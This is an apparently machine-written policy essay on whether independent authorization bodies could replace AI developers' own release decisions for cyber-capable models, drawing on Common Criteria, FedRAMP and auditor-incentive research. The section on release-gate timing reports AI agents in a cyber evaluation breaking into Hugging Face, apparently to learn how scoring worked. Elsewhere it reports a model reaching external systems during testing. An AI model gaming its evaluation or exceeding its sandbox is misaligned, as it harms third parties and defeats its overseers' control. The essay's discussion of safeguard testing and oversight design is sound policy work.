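# Could independent authorization bodies replace developers' own release decisions for cyber-capable AI models?

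## How developers now decide who gets cyber-capable models

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find or exploit software flaws well enough to help attackers substantially. Defenders want the same skill to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. In 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI each built models that they judged too good at hacking for unrestricted release. Each company decided for itself whether, when, and to whom to release its models, a practice called self-gating.

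An authorization body, meaning an organization independent of the developer that can withhold approval, could make some of developers' release decisions instead. Governments already run similar schemes for cloud services and security products, and some have run long enough to learn from. The developers' own record is much shorter and consists mainly of three releases between April and June 2026.

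### Three releases

Anthropic first let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review for any tendency to damage the company's own systems. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and browsers without human steering. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, the safety report published with a new model, and gave the test findings as its reason for offering the model only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

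Anthropic made the offer public on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven outside launch partners got access, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as did more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found software flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. An attacker could use that flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available, but it hoped to release others of the same class once it had good enough safeguards against misuse, such as refusals, monitoring and account checks.

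OpenAI took a different approach a week later. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. Users could reach it through Trusted Access for Cyber, a restricted-access program (one that releases a model only to users the developer has vetted). OpenAI was opening the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but would give GPT-5.4-Cyber only to those in the highest tiers, starting with vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

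Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a more capable model than any it had on sale, while OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was mainly a more permissive version of a model it already sold to the public. OpenAI announced the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on May 7 in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber...* (2026), and stated that it was not meant to be much better at hacking than ordinary GPT-5.5, only more permissive. In OpenAI's example, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw, and the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders wrote it, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would build a workflow for running the exploit against a live target.

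By June Anthropic had adopted much the same design. On June 9 it released one underlying model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5, which went to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted and went to the organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for risky requests. When they detect a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions were affected.

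Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports how much the classifiers block on ExploitBench, a benchmark that divides writing an exploit into 16 measurable steps and uses 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5 reached 10.75 steps on average and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. With the safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after 27 turns on average. In outside testing, a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards across the board) in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic judged these results good enough for a general release, nine weeks after it had withheld Mythos Preview.

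### Five decisions inside a release

Each release involved several decisions, and an outside body could take over some of them and leave the rest.

1. Is the model dangerous? Both companies answered from their own tests, and Anthropic went further than its written rules required. It noted in the Mythos Preview system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, had not required the restriction. It later placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, for models that help with known attack techniques but still depend on people for large operations, and added safeguards anyway.
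2. Do the safeguards suffice? Anthropic's answer for models of the Mythos class was no in April and yes in June. OpenAI considered its safeguards adequate for its current general models, but wanted tighter controls around any model trained to be permissive.
3. Who gets early access? Anthropic chose its first partners by name. OpenAI relied on identity checks and other signs of trustworthiness, which raise problems of their own in the vetting of users.
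4. When does access widen? Anthropic tied this to progress on safeguards, and OpenAI to better verification and monitoring. Neither gave a date or a measurable condition. In October Anthropic opened a wider program with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.
5. When does the developer withdraw the model? Neither company set out conditions for this in its April announcement. The question soon became practical, since Anthropic had to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it.

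The first two questions are largely technical, and an outsider with enough access and skill could check the developer's answers. The third is closer to a decision about rationing. Eleven firms got a head start in securing their products, and three of them (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also sell access to Anthropic's model through their cloud platforms. Starting with companies whose software is so widely used makes sense, but testing the model cannot show who should get access next.

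### Who tests, who certifies, who decides

People often use "assessment," "certification," "accreditation" and "authorization" interchangeably, but they mean different things. Suppose a landlord installs an elevator. An inspector, acting as the assessor, tests the brakes and writes up the results, which is assessment. Certification follows when the inspector's firm issues a certificate stating that the elevator meets the safety code. The firm can do this work because it has accreditation, meaning that a national agency has examined its competence and approved it. Tenants still may not ride until the city's building department gives authorization by granting a permit. The certificate alone is enough to let them ride only where a city rule says so. The tenants want assurance from this process, which means justified confidence that the elevator is safe.

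Of these four, the 2026 releases had only assessment and a permit. Outsiders did some of the assessment. The UK institute tested Fable 5, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the same institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. For its later model Astra, OpenAI again promised tests by government agencies and by safety organizations that it would select. But no agency had accredited the testers, no one certified the models against a shared standard, and each developer issued the permit for its own model.

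In two long-running security schemes, one organization does the assessment and another makes the decision. FedRAMP, a US government program begun in 2011, reviews the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. The cloud provider hires an accredited firm, called a third-party assessment organization (3PAO), to assess the service, and the government decides whether to authorize it. Under Common Criteria, an international standard, accredited laboratories evaluate the security of hardware and software products. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. A product needs this certificate for sale or deployment only where a buyer or regulator requires it.

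### The case for self-gating

The developer knows its model best. Anthropic's staff had worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and could test it with the safeguards off. The first stage of Fable 5's cyber safeguard is a probe that reads the model's internal activations, which no outsider could build or properly examine without deep access. This is a reason to get the evidence from the developer, but not necessarily to let it decide on release. Cities inspect elevators even though the manufacturers know more about them. The developer can also misjudge its model. Anthropic admitted in the Mythos Preview system card that it had found oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model, and that its conclusions increasingly relied on subjective judgment.

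Speed is the better argument for leaving release decisions with developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber 23 days after GPT-5.4-Cyber, and Anthropic changed the behavior of one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of launch. If an authorization body had received Mythos Preview on April 7 and taken three months to review it, its ruling would have come four weeks after Fable 5 went on general sale. Delay also weakens security, because defenders who wait for a model leave flaws unpatched that attackers may find by other means.

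Reputation also gives developers a reason to be careful, because a developer whose model was used to carry out a major attack would lose customers and invite regulation. But most of the damage would fall on the hospitals, banks and utilities under attack, and a company that weighs only its own losses will take more risk than those victims would accept.

The episode also shows a risk of replacing judgment with rules. Anthropic used its discretion to hold Mythos Preview back, which was a better decision than its Responsible Scaling Policy alone would have produced. A body that had enforced that policy to the letter in April would have had no ground for withholding the model.

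### The case against

The same discretion could have led to the opposite decision, and the company exercising it has a product to sell. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that its priority was to "safely release Fable as soon as we could," and it accepted safeguards that would block some harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner. That is a respectable trade, since the inconvenience falls on paying customers. But Anthropic itself judged that the safeguards were now robust enough, and that judgment allowed it to start charging $50 per million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments in which developers meter use). A disinterested judge might have agreed, but nobody was in a position to find out.

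Developers also have no common standard for rating cyber risk. Anthropic uses Tier 1 and Tier 2, while OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical," and each company wrote its own definitions. A bank or government therefore cannot use the labels to tell which of two developers' models is more dangerous.

An applicant that a company turns away cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. Two security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were among the Glasswing launch partners, and a competitor that Anthropic had left out could have asked only Anthropic to reconsider. OpenAI's answer is to use clear, objective criteria and to automate the checks over time. This should make refusals less arbitrary, but OpenAI still writes the criteria and decides who meets them.

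The hardest objection to answer is that another developer might choose differently. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, a commentary from the month of the Mythos announcement, accepts that Anthropic chose reasonably but argues that this should not reassure anyone, because no regulator could have stopped the company from choosing otherwise. Another laboratory could quickly give the general public a model with the same capabilities. It could also publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then copy and run, and no one could then withdraw the model. Anthropic could fix the conflict of interest or the lack of an appeal by reforming its own procedures, but it cannot bind its competitors. A voluntary authorization body could not bind them either, so this objection is an argument for legal power.

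Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the best arrangement is probably one in which third parties govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic was writing about whether a developer has made its case that a system is safe, whereas OpenAI's refusal to "centrally decide" was about which defenders get access. One could consistently want an outside body to make the first decision but not the second.

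### What the companies have promised about outside checks

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored all twelve. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and they took their 65 weighted criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0% (it has nothing on the subject) to 100% on each criterion. Two researchers each scored different parts first, and two more reviewed all the scoring. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%.

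The yardstick is deliberately demanding, so the low totals are not very surprising. The scores on third-party verification are more telling.

| What the company would let outsiders do | Highest scores | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI 25%, G42 25% | Both companies keep it discretionary |
| Verify that security against theft of the model is sufficient | Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 25% | Anthropic planned audits without making them mandatory |
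| Repeat the tests of dangerous capabilities | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | Discretionary |
| Repeat the stress tests of safeguards | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | The other ten score 10% or less |
| Audit the company from outside | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% | Anthropic limits its audit to procedure |
| Publish findings without interference | None | All twelve score 0% |

External audit is the one area where companies scored well, but those scores need some discounting. G42, an Emirati technology company, scored highest, but SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. Anthropic scored 75% for a yearly check on whether it had followed its own procedures, which would not show whether the procedures work. More generally, the scores reflect what companies had put in writing, and their actual practice may be better or worse. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety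 report it had promised. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, so an outside assessor would have had nothing definite to verify.

Both leading companies have since changed their documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offense and a section on input from external experts. By August 2026, the company was also revising its main rulebook, the Preparedness Framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI began preparing the new version and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing.

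Anthropic's changes went further. In February 2026, the company completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the researchers had scored at version 2.2. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and has written rules for outside reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential information. These rules partly address the 0% score on interference. Anthropic (2026) records in its change log that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board of directors, gained the power in April to approve the choice of reviewers and to request a review. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI welcomed the added transparency but judged that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

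The new rules change little for cyber-capable models. An outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version of the report omits important information. The policy has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by misaligned systems and one for automated research. None covers hacking. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of the automated-research threshold, so it would not have triggered a compulsory review. Reviewers have 30 days to comment after they receive the report, but Anthropic does not have to wait for them. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, ordinarily make the final decision on deployment.

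## Deciding what is authorized and writing the standard

Before accepting applications, an authorization body that took over release decisions from a developer's chief executive would have to decide what it approves and what applicants must prove. The governments behind Common Criteria have worked on both questions since the 1990s, and the American scheme has reversed its position on what applicants must prove.

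### How a product gets its certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell a firewall to the Pentagon. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the original American procedure. The company first writes a security target, a document in which it lists the security functions it claims for the product, describes the environment the product will run in, and states how thorough an evaluation it wants. It then hires an accredited laboratory and hands over evidence such as design documents and its own test results. The laboratory checks the claims against the evidence, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities.

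A government scheme then validates the result. In the United States, this is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology founded in 1997 and the NSA now runs. NIAP's validators review the laboratory's work as it proceeds. If they are satisfied, NIAP issues the certificate and adds the firewall to a public list.

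The certificate means that the firewall met the company's claims, not that it is secure. According to GAO, the committee that sets federal policy in this area has warned buyers about the difference. In Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology*, Janine Pedersen, then NIAP's director, compared her program's job to making sure that a car's air conditioner blows cold air when the driver turns the dial to blue. The program does not check features that the company made no claims about.

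Many buyers never read the claims. *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (Larsen, Burton and colleagues, 2006) draws on interviews with vendors, laboratory staff, buyers and officials for a review that the White House ordered. Interviewees complained 31 times that understanding an evaluation result takes expertise that few people have. Many equipment buyers in the Defense Department treated the certificate as a formality, regardless of how much protection the product gave.

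Since July 2002, federal policy has required national security systems, which hold classified information or support intelligence work, to use evaluated products. Civilian agencies may ignore the certificate. Route Fifty's *Changes in store for Common Criteria* (2010) mentioned anecdotal evidence that the requirement was ignored in many procurements.

### Seven levels of scrutiny

The company also chose in its security target how thorough the laboratory's evaluation would be, on a scale of evaluation assurance levels from EAL1 to EAL7. In the current edition of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), each level adds to the one before.

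| Level | Official name | What the evaluators examine | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Interface specification and user guidance, with independent tests | None specified; evaluators search public sources for possible flaws |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and controls against tampering during development | Basic |
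| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Modular design and part of the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally verified designed and tested | Design descriptions in a structured notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal high-level design and a complete independent check of the developer's tests | High |

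A higher level means a deeper examination of whatever the company claimed, not that the company claimed more, so an EAL4 firewall with modest claims may protect a network less well than an EAL2 firewall with ambitious ones. The vast majority of products were evaluated at EAL4 or below. According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level a vendor is likely to be able to afford for an existing product line.

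Critics thought evaluations at the lower levels mostly checked documents. "You are testing the paperwork," Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told the trade publication GCN in 2007. He was exaggerating, since even EAL1 includes independent tests. But Larsen and colleagues had found that evaluations up to EAL4 required no automated review of source code. They thought such a review could catch many common flaws that evaluators were missing.

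### Why the United States stopped letting vendors set the claims

The larger weakness was that vendors wrote the security targets their products were evaluated against. Evaluations often showed that a product did not meet its target. The vendor could then fix the product or narrow the target, and Larsen and colleagues found that narrowing the target was usually the easier way to get a certificate. Similarly, GAO reported that if the laboratory found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could withdraw that feature from the evaluation, although it had to fix any flaws in the features that remained. Some vendors also had their products evaluated in configurations that few customers would use.

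A scheme that only makes vendors tell the truth has some value, because a vendor that cuts a false claim has at least stopped making it. Larsen and colleagues granted this, but pointed out that only sophisticated customers read the documents from which the claim is cut.

The remedy was the protection profile, a set of requirements that someone other than the vendor writes in advance for a whole type of product. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) describes the profile for web browsers, which covers the secure handling of cookies, the deletion of browsing data and the isolation of the process that displays web pages. The vendor still writes a security target, but if it claims to meet a profile, it cannot promise less than the profile requires.

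Profiles had existed from the start, but vendors had not had to use them. In the interviews by Larsen and colleagues, the view that evaluations should require a trusted profile came up 20 times and the opposite view five times. Producers in particular preferred not to have a common standard imposed on them. NIAP took the majority position in early 2010, when it announced, as Route Fifty reported, that it would accept only products that claimed an American profile. If no such profile existed for a product type, its products could get EAL2 at most.

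NIAP later dropped assurance levels. Pedersen explained that two laboratories could evaluate the same product and reach very different results, depending on what they chose to measure, and that one generic scale did not suit every technology. The standard's wording allowed such differences. Ferreira and colleagues cite an instruction that evaluators determine whether a design is an "accurate and complete instantiation" of the security requirements, which two competent people could easily interpret differently. American profiles now set the security functions and the checks for each product type, while European profiles still specify assurance levels.

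NIAP got results that buyers could compare, and vendors learned the requirements early. Samsung got two generations of its Galaxy phone through evaluation before they went on sale, whereas companies under the old system had routinely waited years. In its brochure *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems*, NIAP also promises vendors "more predictability, greater speed, less cost", though a brochure is weak evidence. Other countries also moved toward profiles. According to *As You Like It!*, a blog post by the testing laboratory atsec, the share of evaluations worldwide that claimed conformance to a profile rose from under 5% to over 70% in ten years.

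The change also had drawbacks. A product type that no profile covers is hard to certify. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveyed organizations in Australia and elsewhere, and about 46% of respondents agreed that a missing profile made certification difficult. One complained that Common Criteria had no method for security functions that run partly or wholly in the cloud. Vendors that exceed a profile may get no credit for it, because many profiles now demand "exact conformance," which bars an evaluation from going beyond the profile's scope. Insisting on American profiles was also a step back from mutual recognition, the agreement that let a vendor certify a product once and sell it in many countries.

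A standard written in advance can still be undemanding. NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) was for operating systems whose users were "non-hostile" and well managed. NSA stated that the profile did not cover determined attacks by hostile, well-funded attackers, and the profile assumed that any other system on the network was under the same management. Microsoft's Windows 2000 met it in October 2002 at EAL4, with an extra requirement for fixing flaws, according to the official validation report on the sec-certs website. Many users connected Windows 2000, a general-purpose system, to the internet, where those assumptions did not hold.

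An authorization body for AI should therefore write the minimum claims itself and let nobody lower them. It should also expect the hardest arguments to be about assumptions, because a committee can make a standard easy to meet by assuming benign conditions, just as a vendor can by promising little.

### Four things a body could approve

The boundaries of an AI model are much less clear than those of a firewall, because a developer can put different safeguards around the same weights and offer the results to different users. An authorization body could approve the weights, the model together with its safeguards, the access program, or the developer.

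To approve the weights, the body would test the model with its safeguards off. This covers the worst case, and it is the only sensible choice when a developer wants to publish the weights, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. A ruling on the weights is too blunt for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, so such a ruling would have either kept Fable 5 from everyone or let everyone have Mythos 5. A test of the weights can also miss what users add, since the same model may accomplish much more with better tools and a larger computing budget.

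If the body approves the model together with its safeguards, it judges something closer to what the public gets and rewards the developer for building good safeguards. But anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the safeguards, as do employees who work with an unfiltered version. The approval can also go out of date within days, as Anthropic's early change to one of Fable 5's safeguards showed.

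For a product like GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose safeguards the developer has deliberately loosened, safety depends mostly on who the users are. The body could approve the access program, which covers identity checks, account protection and monitoring. But approving only the program would leave out how capable the model is. A program strict enough for GPT-5.4-Cyber could be far too lax for a much more capable successor, and OpenAI could still offer the successor through it without seeking new approval.

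Finally, the body could license the developer based on its security, staff and testing practices, and let it release models without seeking approval for each one. This would allow the fastest releases, and it is the only one of the four arrangements that directly covers what happens inside the company before release. However, it would not prevent a licensed company from making a bad release decision. Anthropic would probably have qualified for a license in April 2026, yet it had found late oversights in its testing of Claude Mythos Preview. A license that never led to a check on any particular model would also be hard to distinguish from self-gating.

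Release authorizations are most useful when each covers a particular model with particular safeguards for a particular class of users. Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for vetted defenders would then be separate applications that shared one capability test. An application to publish weights would get no credit for safeguards. Licensing the developer is still useful, but mainly before release.

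### A short example standard

A first standard for such applications could be short. The version below shows the form the requirements might take. Its numbers are placeholders, and anyone writing a real standard would have to justify each one.

| Part | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The standard covers any model that, with its safeguards off, can build working exploits for at least 10 of 100 recently patched flaws, spread over five types of software. | The assessor's own runs on a hidden set of flaws, with strong tools and a fixed computing budget; complete logs; the developer's own best results |
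| Safeguard test | Skilled testers who know how the safeguards work obtain prohibited help in fewer than 1% of attempts, at 95% confidence, and find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. | A record of every attempt; the exact version of each safeguard; the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block |
| Monitoring duty | The developer detects at least 90% of staged misuse within 24 hours, suspends the accounts, and reports confirmed serious misuse to the body within 72 hours. | Unannounced exercises in which the assessor plays the attacker; monthly counts of alerts, suspensions and reports |

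The threshold uses several types of software because skill at one may not carry over to another. Anthropic's ExploitBench results, for example, cover flaws in only one browser. The threshold is also absolute, so as ordinary models improve, more of them will cross it, until the body has to review nearly every model. A relative threshold would cover only models better at hacking than any already on general release. That would keep the caseload small, but each approval would raise the threshold for the next review, and a series of small increases in capability could add up to a large risk that nobody had examined. An absolute threshold that the body reconsiders every year seems safer.

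Requiring 95% confidence makes a 1% limit on the miss rate harder to meet. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's classifiers missed three of 410 attempts, or 0.7%. That result would fail, because it is compatible at 95% confidence with a true miss rate as high as 1.9%. With no misses, a developer would need about 300 attempts to pass, because a safeguard with a true miss rate of 1% would get through n attempts without a miss with probability 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. With three misses, the developer would need roughly 775 attempts.

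Even this arithmetic favors the developer, because it treats the attempts as independent. The 410 attempts covered only 41 flaws, and an assessor learns less from ten tries at the same flaw than from one try at each of ten flaws. A benchmark also does not adapt as a human attacker does, which is why the example calls for skilled testers. The classifiers took 27 turns on average to flag an attempt, so the standard would have to define "prohibited help" to include whatever the model had done before the flag.

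None of the three requirements prescribes a type of safeguard. A standard that required classifiers would turn Anthropic's design into a rule. Common Criteria has a looser option than exact conformance, called demonstrable conformance, in which the vendor shows that its own solution solves the problem the profile describes. Buyers then need expertise to judge whether the solution is equivalent, as atsec notes. The example avoids much of this difficulty by specifying the test and letting the developer choose the method.

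For a restricted-access program, the safeguard test would apply only to requests that are off limits even to vetted users. The program would then depend more on monitoring, and the body would also need to set a requirement for how the developer vets its users.

Working groups of vendors, laboratories, government buyers and academics now write NIAP's profiles. Before 2012, according to atsec, groups dominated by developers wrote most of them. Developer dominance is a greater risk in AI, because so many of the people who understand the strongest models work for the companies that make them. The group writing an AI standard also needs to include likely victims of an attack, such as hospitals and banks, and the authorization body should keep the final say over the text.

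Working groups can also be slow. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) gives the NIAP director's timetable for adding quantum-resistant encryption. NIAP would start updating its 52 profiles in fiscal year 2025, and agencies would get the first products late in fiscal 2026. By comparison, Anthropic went from withholding Mythos Preview to selling Fable 5 in nine weeks. An AI standard would do better to separate its lasting requirements from its test sets and numerical limits, so that the body's staff could revise the tests and limits in weeks without reopening the whole text.

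### Where a developer could narrow the claims

Each part of the example lets a developer narrow what it promises. A developer whose model was near the capability threshold could submit it without the tools that customers will use, or with a computing budget so small that the model stops early, and then truthfully report a low score. To prevent this, the assessor has to choose the tools and the budget.

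The weak point of the safeguard test is the list of prohibited requests. If the safeguards keep failing on one kind of request, the developer may propose reclassifying it as ordinary security work, much as vendors withdrew flawed features from their evaluations. The body should write the list and let developers add to it but not delete from it.

A developer could also calculate its detection rate using only the use it sees directly, leaving out customers who reach the model through another company's cloud platform or whose contracts forbid it to store their requests. It could then report a high rate for the part of its business where misuse was least likely. An authorization should therefore cover only the channels that the developer or a partner monitors.

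Assumptions about users are the subtlest way to narrow a claim. A developer could describe the users of a restricted program as verified defenders who act in good faith, and then test only for honest mistakes. This would repeat the NSA's 1999 assumption that users are not hostile. The assessor should play both a criminal who has taken over a defender's account and an employee who has turned hostile, because those are the cases that matter.

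The developer might also submit the model for testing with its safeguards at their strictest setting, then sell it with them at a looser one. Assessors can catch this with little extra work by opening an ordinary customer account and repeating part of the test.

Narrowing the claim is legitimate when a developer cannot make a function safe and switches it off for everyone, because the product narrows too and the public is safer. It is a problem when the developer drops the function from the evaluation but customers can still use it. The body could refuse to exclude a function from the evaluation unless the developer also removes it from the product. It could also list any remaining exclusions in plain language at the top of the authorization, since the buyers whom Larsen and colleagues described would not find them in a technical annex.

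### Does a gate at release come too late?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

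A release gate would not have stopped this, because the damage came from a test rather than a product on sale. Common Criteria offers little guidance here. Audrey Dale, then NIAP's director, told GCN in 2007, "We don't want to evaluate a product in development." That policy is reasonable for firewalls, because an unfinished firewall in a laboratory harms nobody.

A release gate is still useful, though the objection shows that it is not enough. Release exposes a model to a very large number of people, some of them hostile and willing to spend weeks looking for a way around its safeguards. Internal testing involves far fewer people, but the model may run with its safeguards off, and the July agents caused harm without a hostile user. An authorization body would need a check at each stage to reduce both dangers.

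The earlier check is circular, however, because nobody can be sure that a model has crossed the capability threshold until someone tests it, and the test is itself the dangerous part. The trigger therefore has to be something the developer knows beforehand, such as the size of the training run or the fact that the previous model crossed the threshold. Anthropic's 24-hour review before its staff first used Mythos Preview shows that a check at this stage is possible. But developers may test many versions of a model during training, and an outside body that had to approve each one would either delay the research or approve everything with little scrutiny.

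Licensing the developer's test facilities and procedures would be more practical. The license could require the developer to isolate the test systems from the internet, watch the agents while they run, give a named person the means to stop them at once, and report any escape to the body within a day. Inspectors could visit unannounced to check that the isolation held.

Assessors would have to meet the same conditions. An authorization body would mean more testing before release, by more people and at more sites, and the standard above requires assessors to run the model with its safeguards off. Without secure facilities, they could cause another break-in during testing.

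## Choosing and paying assessors so that they report bad news

An authorization body would need assessors who tell it when a model fails, but the usual way of paying assessors discourages this. Under FedRAMP, for example, cloud providers pay the firms that assess them. ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, reported that FedRAMP had created a "back channel" for concerns that assessors might leave out of their official reports for fear of losing clients. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that two assessors had recommended a Microsoft product they could not fully vet. One of the assessors denies this. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, says its system creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet their ethical and contractual duties.

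Assessor capture occurs when an assessor's judgment shifts toward the interests of the company it assesses. Wanting to be hired again is enough to cause this, even without a bribe.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an assessor concludes that a model should fail. It can report this and risk losing the developer's business, or it can pass the model and risk that someone finds out. If the assessor cares only about money, honest reporting pays when

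p × L > q × V

Here p is the chance that someone discovers a false pass, and L is what the assessor loses if that happens. The variable q is the added chance of losing the client after a bad report, and V is the value of that client's future business.

Suppose the developer's future business is worth $2 million to the assessor, and a bad report makes losing it 50 percentage points more likely. Honesty then costs the assessor $1 million on average. If the chance that a false pass comes to light (p) is 5%, the assessor's resulting loss (L) must exceed $20 million for honesty to pay. A nonprofit with $5 million in the bank can lose at most $5 million, whatever its contract says, so p would have to be above 20%.

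The real threshold is probably higher, because the client can leave at the next contract, while a false pass may take years to surface. If it takes five years and the assessor discounts the future at 10% a year, L must exceed $32 million. Other clients may also avoid an assessor with a reputation for strictness. If a bad report made four other developers, each worth $2 million, 10 percentage points more likely to go elsewhere, honesty would cost the assessor a further $800,000 in expected business. That would raise the threshold from $20 million to $36 million, even without the delay.

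For cyber-capable models, p may be especially low. A hospital that suffers a break-in may never learn whether an AI model wrote the exploit, let alone which one, so the harm may never be traced to the assessor who passed the model.

Raising L alone does not reliably solve the problem. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, had about 85,000 employees and a worldwide reputation to lose. It earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen collapsed in 2002, after Enron's accounts proved false and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice (the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict). The partners on the Enron account had different incentives from the firm as a whole, because their careers depended on that one client and most of the loss from a scandal would fall on colleagues who had never worked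 for it.

The condition also leaves out professional pride, which the General Services Administration relies on in its defense of FedRAMP. Many assessors would report a failure even if they lost money by doing so. But the body cannot easily tell which assessors would, so it should choose rules that also work on those who wouldn't.

FedRAMP's back channel is meant to lower q, because a client cannot punish an assessor for a complaint it never hears about. But the official report stays as favorable as before, so it still misleads anyone who relies on it.

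### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such rules can change what assessors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a 1996 court order, many plants there must have an auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Under the old rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

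The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. The auditors knew about these back-checks in advance.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

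Audits under the old rules were highly unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a chimney, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution and had been choosing not to report it.

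The plants' emissions then fell modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its heaviest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations. Honest reports reduced pollution because plants had reason to fear what the regulator would do with them. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment in its own audit program.

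Random assignment lowers q in the condition, because a plant that dislikes a report cannot pick another auditor the next year. Central payment also lowers q, and it stops the plant from withholding the fee until it likes the result. Back-checks raise p. Paying auditors for accuracy raises L, because an auditor who files a false reading now loses money.

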